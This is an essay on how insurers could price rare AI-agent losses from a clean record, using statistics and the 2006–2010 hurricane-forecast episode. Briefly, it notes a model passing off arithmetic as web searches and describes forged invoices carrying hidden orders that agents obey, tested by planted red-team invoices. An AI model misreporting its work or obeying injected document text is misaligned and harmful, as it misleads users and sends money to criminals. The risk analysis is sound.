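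A narrower version of Barnett's complaint still holds. Two theories that agree so far may both be reasonable, but 80 percent is a confident estimate, and confidence normally comes from knowing something about how a process works. People with that knowledge can usually predict something else before the final outcome, as the levee engineer could predict what a soil sample will contain.

### An unchanged process is also an assumption

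In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a word, "grue", that makes it hard for sceptics to imply, as they sometimes do, that they are only reading the loss record while their opponents speculate. An object is grue if someone has examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. If the date is in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald that anyone examines after the date.

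An underwriter can do the same with losses. One hypothesis is that agents cost $1,000 per policy a year, and another is that they cost $1,000 until the end of 2027 and $1 million after that. Every claim filed so far fits both, so the record cannot prove that the process will stay the same. The second hypothesis mentions a date, but that does not by itself rule it out. Goodman pointed out that people who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". His own reason for preferring "green" was that, unlike "grue", it has a long history of successful use in predictions.

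None of this makes every imaginable shift as credible as no shift, partly because there are too many imaginable shifts. An underwriter could invent a hypothesis for each of the next hundred years, each saying that the first shift happens in that year. At most one can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 percent. If she gives a total of 10 percent to a shift at some point in the century and has no reason to prefer any year, each year gets 0.1 percent, for an expected loss of about $2,000, though even this figure depends on the 10 percent she chose.

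Imagined improvements after 2027 can offset only a small chance of an imagined disaster. Even if agents became perfectly safe, that would save only $1,000 per policy, while the disaster costs $1 million. A 0.1 percent chance of the disaster therefore adds as much to the expected loss as guaranteed perfect safety would remove.

Knowing the causes of a behavior does more to separate credible predictions of a shift from idle ones. An emerald is green largely because of traces of chromium in the crystal, and nobody knows of anything that will happen to chromium on Goodman's date. The cause of an AI agent's behavior does change, because developers replace the model every few months. The replacement sometimes behaves in a new way, as GPT-5.1 did when it began passing off arithmetic as web searches. This gives us a reason to expect a shift at the next release that we don't have for an arbitrary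 date. The same reasoning helps the sceptic when a company runs one fixed model on one fixed task, because the fixed causes are a reason to assume that the process hasn't changed.

### From extinction to insurance

Barnett, S.K. and the others are arguing about human extinction, and some of their arguments don't apply to insurance premiums. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, but an insurer that pays a few $1 million claims can revise its prices the next year, provided the claims don't bankrupt it. Faults in shared models also vary in severity. A provider that can suffer a week-long outage will probably suffer some short ones first, so an insurer has less excuse for saying that only a disaster could test its warning.

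An insurer can also break its question into parts it can check. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* distinguishes proximate estimates, such as the share of COVID patients who needed a hospital, from an ultimate estimate, the share of infected people who died. With AI, the proximate estimates include how often current safety methods fail, and the ultimate one is the probability of doom. The essay objects to compressing laboratory findings into a figure such as "15% chance of extinction", because each step requires a judgment about something unprecedented. An insurer that measures how often agents pay forged invoices needs fewer steps to set a price. It still has to judge how many customers one forgery could hit on the same day, and the objection applies to that part of the premium.

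The complaint about rewriting forecasts applies fully to insurers, and it should be easier to prove against them than against philosophers. Where insurers have to file the reasons for their rates, a regulator can compare this year's forecast with last year's.

### A test for a shift claim

A claim that a shift is coming can be tested against evidence if it includes a mechanism, a trigger, a period, a size, and an observation that would lower the claim's probability. The mechanism gives people something to inspect before any losses occur. The trigger and the period prevent the underwriter from postponing the predicted shift after every quiet year. The size stops her from choosing whatever loss would produce the premium she wants. She must name the observation in advance, and it must be one she could plausibly make.

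Here are two claims that an underwriter in the worked example might make.

| | Vague claim | Specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | AI agents are improving so fast that a catastrophic loss could come at any time. | Criminals will hide orders in invoices, and agents that share a model will obey them. |
| Mechanism | None beyond "improving" | The model confuses text in a document with its user's instructions, so one forged invoice works on every customer. |
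| Trigger | None | Companies let agents pay invoices without a person's approval. |
| Period | "At any time" | The twelve months after that change |
| Size | "Catastrophic" | $1 million per policy, with a probability of 1 percent |
| Observation that would lower the probability | None | Hired attackers plant 1,000 forged invoices in copies of customers' systems, and the agents pay none of them. |

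Because the claim is specific, the customer can challenge it. He can dispute the 1 percent, ask why the loss would reach $1 million, or pay for the attack himself. If the underwriter has said that she would lower her estimate to 0.1 percent after a clean result, then a clean result cuts the expected loss from $11,000 to $2,000, and she cannot decide afterwards that the test was too easy. The claim could still be wrong, because her two probabilities may be poor guesses and real criminals may find a trick that the hired attackers missed.

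A sceptic should have to pass the same test. "Nothing has changed" is as vague as "anything could happen". He could instead predict that the average loss per policy will stay below $2,000 in the first year of automatic payments, because banks will reverse most bad transfers. He could also agree to give up this view if banks reverse fewer than half of them.

The vague claim fails on all five counts, but it is more likely to be true than the specific one, because a forged invoice is only one of many ways a catastrophic loss could happen. An underwriter who priced only the ways she could specify would charge nothing for the ones she had not thought of. The vague claim is a reason for her to look for those, but she cannot use it to work out what to charge for them.

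## How much does a clean loss record rule out?

A clean loss record is one with no case of the feared event. It almost always lowers a reasonable estimate of how often the event happens, but how much it lowers the estimate depends on how many separate chances the event had to occur.

### A million trials or five

Suppose an insurer covers 200,000 companies for five years, which makes a million policy-years, and none of them suffers the $1 million loss in the worked example. If the loss strikes companies independently, each policy-year is a separate trial. With a yearly probability of p, the chance of no loss in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

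p = 3/n

At any higher p, the insurer would have had more than a 95 percent chance of at least one loss. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report a series of operations without a complication. For a million policy-years, the rule gives a bound of 3 in a million, so the feared loss adds at most $3 to the expected loss per policy. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the RAND Corporation used similar reasoning to calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

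If the feared event is a common shock, such as a fault in a model that all 200,000 companies use, it hits either everyone or no one in a given year, so the insurer's five years of data count as only five trials. Solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 45 percent on the event's annual probability. (The shortcut would give 60 percent, but it works only for more than about 30 trials.) The upper limit on the expected loss is about $451,000 per policy instead of $1,003, although the claims files are identical. It would take 299 clean years to lower the bound to 1 percent, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 percent.

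Most real risks lie somewhere between these extremes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe the range with two numbers. One is x, the probability that a piece of software fails any given test, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. The chance of passing all n tests is

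(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, the chance of passing every test is 1 − x, however many tests there are. Software that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average and the chance rises to 36 percent, about the same as for 100 independent tests.

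Salako and Zhao also found that a very long clean record can reduce confidence. They considered an assessor who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that failures cluster, and who makes the most pessimistic assumption about which software this applies to. As clean tests accumulate, her confidence that the software fails less than once in 10,000 uses first rises and then falls towards zero. Software with any independent failures should eventually fail a test, so a very long clean run suggests that the tests were too easy or that nobody noticed the failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that confidence does not collapse in this way if the assessor allows for software with no faults at all. Few insurers would believe that an AI agent has no faults, but they could reasonably believe that a particular shift will never happen.

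The number of trials also depends on whether anyone would have noticed a loss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a fault in a shared model can cause losses for two years before customers discover it, the last two of the insurer's five years can't yet be counted as clean. That leaves three trials and a bound of 63 percent.

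Even the 45 percent figure assumes that the yearly probability was the same in all five years and will be the same in the sixth. Engineers who assess self-driving cars face this problem whenever the software changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes earlier work that uses safe driving before a change to argue for safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. An underwriter who fears a regime change doubts that assumption.

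### Why the bound is a poor estimate

A shock can be unlikely even when the upper bound on its probability is 45 percent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss two chemicals that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The older one caused a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent for the new chemical, twelve times the old rate, though nobody had a reason to think it was so much worse. Winkler and colleagues started from the old rate, allowed for a 5 percent chance that the new rate was more than five times as high, and updated on the 167 patients. Their estimate was 0.022 percent, about one-eightieth of the bound.

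With so few trials, the starting belief largely determines the answer. If an underwriter starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, her estimate after five clean years is 14 percent, and the expected loss is about $144,000. If she starts at 1 percent, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from about ten years of observation, her estimate falls to 0.67 percent and the expected loss falls from $11,000 to about $7,700. That $3,300 reduction is far smaller than the gap of about $136,000 between the expected losses from the two starting beliefs.

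An insurer might use the upper bound anyway, to be cautious. Drug companies do something similar when they estimate the frequency of a side effect that appeared only after the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance favors the rule of three here, and that the rule can make such effects look more common than they are. Winkler and colleagues also show that a deliberately high figure isn't always cautious. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 babies had tested negative. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 percent if they used the upper bound for the rate of false alarms, and 5.3 percent if they used their best estimate of that rate. They recommend being candid about the whole range of uncertainty. An insurer can do this by using its best estimate of q, the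 yearly probability of the shift, to calculate the expected loss, and using the risk loading to charge for the uncertainty. If it also inflates q, it charges for that uncertainty twice.

### A threshold in the next ten generations

The probability of a shift may also rise as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI agents become dangerous at some threshold of ability, and that the threshold, if it exists, is equally likely to be reached in any of the next ten generations of models. Suppose also that the first five generations pass safely.

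A simple example has twenty equally likely possibilities. In ten of them the threshold exists, each time at a different one of ten generations, and in the other ten it does not exist. Five safe generations eliminate five possibilities and leave fifteen. The threshold exists in five of these, so its probability has fallen from 50 to 33 percent. But the probability that it lies at the next generation has risen from 1 in 20, or 5 percent, to 1 in 15, or 6.7 percent.

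Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, give the general solution, using the example of a letter that may or may not be in one of several desk drawers. If the starting probability is L, there are n places to look and the first i are empty, then

probability that it exists = L(n − i)/(n − iL)

probability that it is in the next place = L/(n − iL)

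With L at 50 percent and n at 10, the figures develop as follows.

| Generations passed safely | Threshold exists | Threshold is at the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0% | — |

Each safe generation makes it less likely that the threshold exists (middle column) but more likely that the next generation will cross it (last column), so a sceptic who cites the first trend and an underwriter who cites the second are both right. A regulator deciding whether the threshold exists at all should use the middle column, while an insurer selling a policy that covers only the next generation should use the last. If crossing the threshold costs $1 million per policy, the insurer's expected loss rises from $51,000 to about $68,000 after five generations without a claim.

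This obeys the rule that today's belief must equal the average of tomorrow's, though it looks like the mistake of counting a quiet year as a sign of danger. At the start, the threshold has a 5 percent chance of being at generation six. There is a 25 percent chance that it turns up in the first five generations, which lowers that figure to zero, and a 75 percent chance that those generations pass safely, which raises it to 6.7 percent. The average, weighted by those chances, is still 5 percent.

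Falk and colleagues make the same point with a scene from a Graham Greene novel, in which six guests are invited to pull Christmas crackers from a barrel. Five contain large cheques, and the sixth may contain a bomb. One guest rushes to go first because she thinks the odds will get worse. If there is a 50 percent chance of a bomb, each guest's risk before the game starts is 1 in 12, whatever their place in line. Later guests face worse odds when their turn comes, but only if the bomb has not already gone off.

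The increase depends on the assumption that every generation is equally likely to contain the threshold. If each generation is instead half as likely to contain it as the one before, the probability that the threshold is at the next generation starts at 25 percent and falls to 1.5 percent after five safe ones. If the threshold could lie at any of the next hundred generations with equal probability, five safe ones lower the probability that it exists only from 50 to 48.7 percent. The two sides therefore need to argue about where the threshold could be and why, since the record alone is not enough to settle the question. The original claim is falsifiable, because its probability falls to zero after ten safe generations. An underwriter who then extends the range to twenty is making a different claim.

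### The peso problem

Economists have had a similar argument for decades. They say a sample has a peso problem when it contains fewer disasters than expected from their true probability, often none, so that standard methods give misleading results. The name comes from Mexico, where interest rates on pesos in the early 1970s were higher than on dollars, although the exchange rate had not moved since 1954. Judging by the exchange-rate record alone, investors were earning extra interest for a risk that did not exist. In 1976 the government devalued the peso. This doesn't show that such fears are usually right, because economists probably wouldn't have named the problem after the peso if the devaluation had never happened.

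The larger dispute is about why shares earn so much more than safe investments. Some economists say this is because investors fear a rare economic collapse, which may be missing from the data. This resembles an underwriter's argument that a high AI premium is fair because the worst loss has not happened yet. The economist John Campbell called rare disasters "dark matter for economists", after the matter that cosmologists cannot see but need to explain how stars and galaxies move.

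### How much of the answer comes from theory?

Chen, Dou and Kogan (2019), in *Measuring "Dark Matter" in Asset Pricing Models*, developed a way to measure how heavily a model relies on things that are hard to observe. They estimate the same unknowns twice, for example the probability and size of disasters. The first estimate uses only the economic record, and the second also uses the theory that links those unknowns to share prices. With one unknown, the measure is

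(variance of the first estimate ÷ variance of the second) − 1

When there are several unknowns, they use the combination that gives the largest ratio. A measure of 99 means that economists would need a record 100 times as long to learn from the record alone what they appear to learn by adding the theory. The theory is a great help if it is right, but it gives them false precision if it is wrong.

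The theory is also hard to test when the measure is large. In a simple example, a share's price depends on how fast its dividend grows. If investors require a return of 3 percent, the share is worth 33 times its dividend with no growth and 46 times with growth of 0.8 percent a year. Dividends in the example vary so much that even a century of data could not reliably distinguish these two growth rates. An economist can therefore correct a wrong price prediction by slightly changing the assumed growth rate, and the dividend record will not rule out the new rate.

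This reduces a test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real error in the theory. The effective size of an error is divided by √(1 + the measure). In the example the measure is 83.9, so an error of six standard deviations, which would normally be obvious, is effectively one of about 0.65. Chen and colleagues calculate that even the best test would detect it at most 8.9 percent of the time. As the measure grows without limit, the power falls to the rate at which the test would reject a correct theory by chance.

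The analysis of rare disasters uses American consumption and share returns from 1929 to 2011. It compares four versions of one model, all of which match the average extra return on shares, about 5 percent a year, and are compatible with the consumption record. The versions differ in how strongly investors dislike risk and in how rare and large the disasters are.

| Investors' risk aversion | Yearly probability of disaster | Average disaster (fall in log consumption) | Dark matter measure |
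|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31% | 0.38 | 17,800 |
| 24 | 0.07% | 0.11 | 560 |
| 3 | 3.96% | 0.29 | 74 |
| 24 | 1.81% | 0.07 | 1.49 |

An economist would need about 1.5 million years of consumption data to match the precision that the theory appears to provide in the first version, and about 200 years in the last. When Chen and colleagues simulated 2,200 years of data, tests were much worse at detecting errors in the first version than in the third. The first version was also more likely to fit past data well but new data badly. Chen and colleagues point out that large enough disasters can produce any extra return on shares in this model, however rare they are, and sceptics make the same complaint about AI premiums.

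Chen, Dou and Kogan (2017) described a common defense of such models in slides for an early version of *Measuring the "Dark Matter" in Asset Pricing Models*. The defense is that a model's assumptions are acceptable if the data do not reject them, and that explaining prices counts in the model's favor. This is weak when the measure is large, because the data would probably not have rejected the assumptions even if they were wrong.

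A high score on this measure does not show that a theory is false. Chen and colleagues say that the measure can compare versions of one model but not models with different structures, because adding unknowns to a model can lower its score without making it more reliable. In a model where the probability of disaster changes over time, the score was about 1,500 when they treated investors' risk aversion as unknown and about 446,000 when they treated it as known.

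Nobody in this literature has calculated a dark matter measure for an AI premium, and what follows is only an analogy. Suppose an underwriter has seen five years without a common shock and says that q is between 0.5 and 1.5 percent. The record alone is consistent with any value from zero to 45 percent. If q is about 1 percent, estimating it that precisely by counting shocks alone would take roughly 1,500 years of data, 300 times what she has. A customer or regulator could ask her where the rest of her precision comes from. If it comes from tests of the shared model or knowledge of how it fails, they can examine that evidence. If she chose the range because it supports the premium she wanted, they have found the problem. They should ask the same question of a sceptic who says that q is below 0.1 percent, because establishing that from the record alone would take about 3,000 clean years.

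The comparison with finance is imperfect because share prices come from a market and may reflect what investors know. An insurer sets its own premium, so it can't use the premium as evidence of the risk.

### Is there a lowest reasonable probability?

Some people avoid estimating q by assuming it cannot be very small. They reason that nobody can be 99 percent sure about something unprecedented, so the chance of a catastrophe must be at least 1 percent, or even 5 percent. In the worked example, a 1 percent minimum adds $10,000 to the expected loss before anyone has given a reason to expect a shift.

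From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that past disasters do not imply at least a 1 percent chance of one that is orders of magnitude larger, because probabilities in large systems are often very close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. The essay adds that past industrial and scientific revolutions all ran into diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence.

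The coin example only works if the coins are fair and independent. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the coins are two-headed, the chance of 40 heads is about 1 in 1,000, a billion times higher than before. A common shock has the same effect on an insurer's estimate. The essay attributes a related reply to the AI researcher Neel Nanda, that a person's reasoning about a large system can go wrong however large the system is. It answers that a conclusion backed by a lot of evidence should stand until someone finds contrary evidence or a flaw in the method.

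Doubt about one's own model limits how low an estimate can go, but the limit depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and what would happen if it were. In the coin example, the limit is 0.1 percent because that is the chance of trick coins. There is no general reason for it to be 1 percent. A clean record can't set a minimum either, because it is always compatible with a probability of zero.

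One reader replied to the essay that his low estimate of extinction risk was a sum of small probabilities for several specific scenarios, such as a model trained towards the wrong goal. He wondered whether he had good reasons for each one or was only reluctant to write down zero. The distinction matters for an insurer because, if she has evidence for ten separate ways a shared model could fail, she should add up their probabilities, and the total may well exceed 1 percent.

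If she instead assigns every danger she can imagine a probability of at least 1 percent a year, even a short clean record will count heavily against her estimates. A single common shock with that probability would leave five years clean 95 percent of the time, so she learns almost nothing about it. But if she lists a hundred independent shocks at 1 percent each, the chance that none happens in five years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Five clean years would therefore be strong evidence that many of the hundred estimates are too high, though they wouldn't show which ones.

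## What happened when insurers priced a shift before it appeared in their losses?

Hurricanes cost American insurers more than $80 billion in 2004 and 2005. In 2006 the three main firms that sell computer models of hurricane losses, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), AIR Worldwide and EQECAT, released versions based on the assumption that hurricanes would be more active from 2006 to 2010. According to a 2009 Society of Actuaries article by Karen Clark, who founded AIR and later left it, RMS and AIR raised expected losses by about 40 percent nationwide, and EQECAT by 35 to 37 percent. The 2004 and 2005 seasons had prompted the change, but two seasons can't establish a new average, so customers were paying for a forecast. Because the forecast had dates and a size, it is one of the few warnings of a regime change that anyone can check against what happened.

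### Four scientists in Bermuda

RMS had reasons to expect more storms. Three of its employees, Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, reported in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (2007) that an average of 8.5 hurricanes a year had formed in the Atlantic since 1995, compared with 6.2 since 1950. Hurricanes draw energy from warm water, and the Atlantic had warmed. Some scientists blamed a natural cycle lasting decades and others blamed climate change, but most expected the increased activity to continue for at least ten years.

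Insurers pay only for hurricanes that reach land, so RMS needed a forecast of landfalls. In October 2005 it gathered four hurricane scientists in Bermuda and asked each for the probability that yearly landfalls would exceed various rates. RMS converted the answers into expected rates and averaged them. This gave a forecast of 2.1 US hurricane landfalls a year, up from a long-term average of 1.7, and 0.9 major hurricane landfalls, up from about 0.66. Major hurricanes do most of the damage, so expected losses rose by a larger percentage than the expected number of storms.

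As a check, Lonfat and colleagues multiplied the 3.9 major hurricanes expected in the Atlantic each year by 27 percent, the average share that reach the American coast as major hurricanes. The result was about one major landfall a year, close to the panel's answer. But they reported that only about 10 percent had reached the coast as major hurricanes between 1995 and 2003. At that share, 3.9 storms would produce 0.4 major landfalls a year, fewer than the long-term average. They expected the share to return to between 20 and 30 percent over decades, which doesn't help much with a five-year forecast.

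The four scientists' close agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. All four already believed that hurricane activity was rising, although their field was divided on the question, according to *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, St. John's (2010) investigation for the Sarasota Herald-Tribune. One of them, Jim Elsner, told her, "We were just winging it." By 2010 two of the four no longer supported the estimates, while a third, Tom Knutson, said he would give the same assessment again.

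RMS held further panels, and in 2008 it asked seven experts to rank 39 forecasting models. One of the experts, Roger Pielke, was an environmental scientist who had already criticized the forecasts. He later ranked the models with a random number generator and got nearly the same result. The result therefore depended mostly on which models RMS had listed, and the experts would probably have produced a high figure whether or not the risk had risen.

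### Florida's objections

Florida requires a state commission to approve hurricane models before insurers can use them to set home insurance rates. RMS submitted its five-year model but withdrew it in May 2007, after the commission's reviewers said the model fell short of several standards. Claims Journal reported that the reviewers questioned how RMS had chosen its experts, what it had asked them, and its use of years with warm seas. They also could not verify that using an expert panel was an acceptable method. The commission had no rule against five-year forecasts.

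Two consumer groups had already urged state regulators in March to reject such models. RMS replied that the long-term average "significantly underestimates the hazard posed by hurricanes for the foreseeable future." The groups complained that only Florida and Georgia had acted and that coastal customers elsewhere were paying more. Robert Hartwig, chief economist of an insurance industry institute, disagreed with them about the withdrawal and accused Florida of denial about hurricanes in general.

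Even in Florida, where the commission could keep the model out of rate filings, the model still affected premiums. St. John found that reinsurers, who sell insurance to insurers, had begun using the higher figures months before RMS finished the model. A.M. Best, which rates the financial strength of insurers, used the model to test whether they could survive two severe hurricanes in a row. To pass, the industry needed to hold another $82 billion of capital in reserve. Capital costs money, and State Farm's purchase of more reinsurance led to a 47 percent rate increase for its Florida customers.

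### The five seasons

The United States had no hurricane landfalls in 2006, one in 2007, three in 2008, and none in 2009 or 2010. Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* reports Clark's final count of insured losses, which assumes a long-term average of $10 billion a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Insured losses, 2006–2010 |
|---|---|
| EQECAT | $68.2 billion |
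| RMS | $67.2 billion |
| AIR | $60.4 billion |
| Long-term average | $50 billion |
| Actual losses | $15.2 billion |

Clark was not neutral, since she had run AIR, a competitor of RMS, and had argued against rushing the new models into use. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2010), the modeling firms said her conclusions rested on wrong assumptions and misrepresentations. But her table shows that the long-term average also overestimated losses, by about $35 billion, compared with $52 billion for RMS.

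Dollar losses are a poor test over five years because a few terrible seasons account for much of the long-term average. With one season left, Pielke (2009), in *Evaluation of RMS Hurricane Damage Forecast 2006-2010*, calculated that RMS could still claim success on the five-year total if insured losses in 2010 reached $23 billion. A single storm in the right place could therefore have changed the forecast from a failure to a success. Losses had been that high in 7 of the previous 110 years, so the chance was about 6 percent.

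RMS had been partly right about the Atlantic. Nineteen hurricanes formed from 2006 to 2008, slightly more than the long-term average of 17.7 but well short of the 25 that Clark derived from RMS's figures. In *Summary of 2010 Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity*, Klotzbach and Gray (2010) wrote that activity that year was well above average and that the United States was "very fortunate" to escape a landfall. The forecast failed mainly in predicting what share of hurricanes would reach the coast, and RMS's own data had already shown a problem there.

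### Could two quiet years count against it?

RMS kept its 40 percent increase after the quiet season of 2006, and again after 2007. Each new forecast covered the next five years, so the period in which the losses were expected moved forward by a year each time. In December 2007 Pielke compared the first two seasons with the original forecast. Robert Muir-Wood of RMS replied that nobody could draw a scientific conclusion from two years without hurricane losses. He added that average losses over the past five years were still far above the long-term average. But those five years included 2004 and 2005, the seasons that had prompted the forecast, so they couldn't be used to test it.

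Pielke (2007), in *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation*, asked whether RMS still stood by its original forecast for 2006 to 2010. A company that won't answer this question is open to the unfalsifiability objection, even if its original forecast was testable. RMS did say that each year's panel took account of recent quiet seasons, and its estimates eventually fell. The 2008 panel lowered the rate of major landfalls from 0.9 to 0.8 a year, and in 2009 RMS cut its estimated increase in losses to 25 percent.

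AIR revised its model sooner. In 2007 it stopped forecasting sea temperatures and based the model on past seasons when the ocean was warm, which cut the increase in its loss estimates from 40 to 16 percent. It also renamed the model from "near-term" to "warm SST conditioned" (SST stands for sea surface temperature). The new model estimated expected losses if the sea was warm, a more modest claim than a forecast of the next five years.

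A broker told St. John that many underwriters had been quick to adopt RMS's higher estimates but set aside the lower ones. Premiums set this way will drift upward even when the risk stays the same.

### How much the lull should have counted

The number of landfalls is a better test than dollar losses because one freak storm changes it by only one. If storms arrive independently and the expected number over five years is m, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k landfalls:

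e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

To compare a long-term expectation of a landfalls with a raised expectation of b, divide one chance by the other. The factorials cancel and leave the likelihood ratio in favor of the long-term rate:

e^(b − a) × (a ÷ b)^k

At 1.7 landfalls a year, a is 8.5. The value of b depends on which account of the forecast we use. The RMS panel's rate of 2.1 a year gives 10.5 landfalls, St. John reported at least 11, and Clark's reconstruction of 2.4 a year gives 12. With b at 11 and four actual landfalls, the ratio is 12.2 × 0.36, or about 4.3.

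| Expected landfalls in five years | Chance of exactly four | Ratio in favor of the long-term rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 (long-term average) | 4.4% | — |
| 10.5 (RMS panel) | 1.4% | 3.2 |
| 11 (St. John) | 1.0% | 4.3 |
| 12 (Clark) | 0.5% | 8.3 |

The lull was therefore about 4 to 8 times as likely under the long-term rate as under the raised rate on the critics' figures, and about 3 times as likely on RMS's own. Someone who gave the raised rate even odds before the lull should have given it a probability of 11 to 24 percent afterward, and someone who began 90 percent sure of it should have ended between 52 and 74 percent. The factors of 3 to 8 are somewhat too high if storms cluster, because clustering makes long lulls more common at any average rate.

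The same formula largely supports Muir-Wood about the first two years. A single landfall across 2006 and 2007 favors the long-term rate by a factor of 1.8 if the alternative is 2.1 landfalls a year, and by 2.9 if it is 2.4. A forecaster who had given the higher rate a 50 percent chance would have lowered that to 36 or 26 percent. This is weak evidence, but a forecaster who keeps the same 40 percent increase needs some new reason.

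The storms before the lull also count as evidence. Lonfat and colleagues give an average of 2.4 landfalls a year from 1995 to 2005, or about 26 in eleven years. This favors RMS's rate of 2.1 over 1.7 by a factor of about 3, but the next five years almost exactly cancel that advantage. Over all sixteen years there were about 30 landfalls, or 1.9 a year, midway between the two rates. Starting the count in 1995 helps RMS a little, since people chose that year because activity had risen. The landfall record never strongly supported either side, and the 40 percent increase was based on the ocean data and the panel.

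More data would have settled the matter very slowly. If the true rate is 1.7, it takes more than 70 years on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 against a rate of 2.1, and about 26 years against a rate of 2.4. Pielke had reached a similar conclusion in a 2009 paper, whose abstract he reprinted in *82 billion prediction* (2010). He argued that it would take decades, if not longer, to know whether a successful five-year forecast was due to skill or chance. He advised insurers to start from the long-term average and clearly identify any departure from it, so that customers could see which part of the price came from evidence and which from judgment.

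### Where the medium-term view stands now

After twelve years of publishing medium-term hurricane forecasts, RMS told InsuranceERM that it had no plans to withdraw its model, though it no longer relied on expert panels (*RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling*). RMS said it had applied the model to every five-year period in the previous 50 years and found that it predicted hurricane activity better than the long-term average did.

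The right test of a forecast is whether it beats the long-term average. University of Colorado's *Catastrophe Models* gives the example of a nineteenth-century scientist whose tornado predictions were 96 percent accurate, when predicting "no tornadoes" every day would have been 98.5 percent accurate. But the developers of the RMS model knew the history of those 50 years when they built it, and it is easier for a model to fit old data than to predict new data. Moody's now owns RMS, and its *Discover what's coming up in Version 25* confirms that the current version of the model includes both long-term and medium-term rates. Customers can choose between them, which is closer to Pielke's advice than RMS's original recommendation that insurers and regulators use the new medium-term rates for all standard purposes.

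Both sides can cite later seasons. At least one hurricane hit the continental United States every year from 2016 to 2024, including very expensive ones such as Harvey, Irma and Ian. None did in 2025, according to NOAA's *2025 Atlantic hurricane season marked high powered storms no US landfalling hurricanes* (2025). In 2026 only one hurricane formed in the Atlantic, the fewest since 1925. That hurricane, Isaias, hit the Florida Panhandle and did an estimated $2 billion to $4 billion of damage.

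The 2026 season also shows that forecasters can know which mechanisms are at work and still misjudge their combined effect. The Atlantic was much warmer than average at the peak of the season, but a powerful El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, produced winds that tore storms apart. WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026) reports that Colorado State University's April forecast was for 73 percent of normal activity and its August forecast was for 41 percent, while the season produced 16 percent. The forecasters knew about El Niño and revised their figures in the right direction each time, but their last forecast was still about two and a half times the actual figure.

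### When the record was too reassuring

Insurers have also made the opposite mistake, and it has cost them more. Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida in August 1992 and bankrupted several insurers. Pielke, Landsea and colleagues write in *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* that by the end of that decade, many in the industry had realized that they had underestimated their exposure to catastrophes, and a catastrophe-modeling business had developed.

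The recent record before Andrew was unusually quiet. Lonfat and colleagues show that Florida averaged 0.24 hurricanes a year from 1970 to 1994, a little over a third of its average since 1900. Meanwhile, people built many houses on the coast. Insurers could have seen the danger from a longer record of storms and a count of houses, without a theory of changing weather. Weinkle (2013), in *The Prediction Racket*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Pielke, found no long-term trend in hurricane landfalls worldwide and attributed rising losses to changes in society. The process that generated losses had changed mostly because of development on land, rather than changes in the weather.

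*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines how insurers priced four other kinds of catastrophe. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in showing that insurers can price new risks. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. Insurers then excluded terrorism, as many now exclude AI, or charged far more for it. The price per dollar of coverage for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

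Life insurers had long used epidemic data to plan for a sudden rise in deaths, and they fared fairly well in the COVID-19 pandemic. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed that their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Cyber insurers had even less reason to think about disease, and their claims surged in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes the surge largely to criminals exploiting remote work and public anxiety.

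### When charging ahead of the record worked

Nuclear insurers seem to have estimated the risk of serious accidents more accurately than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest official estimate at the time was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of accidents found that the insurers' figure was closer to the actual rate.

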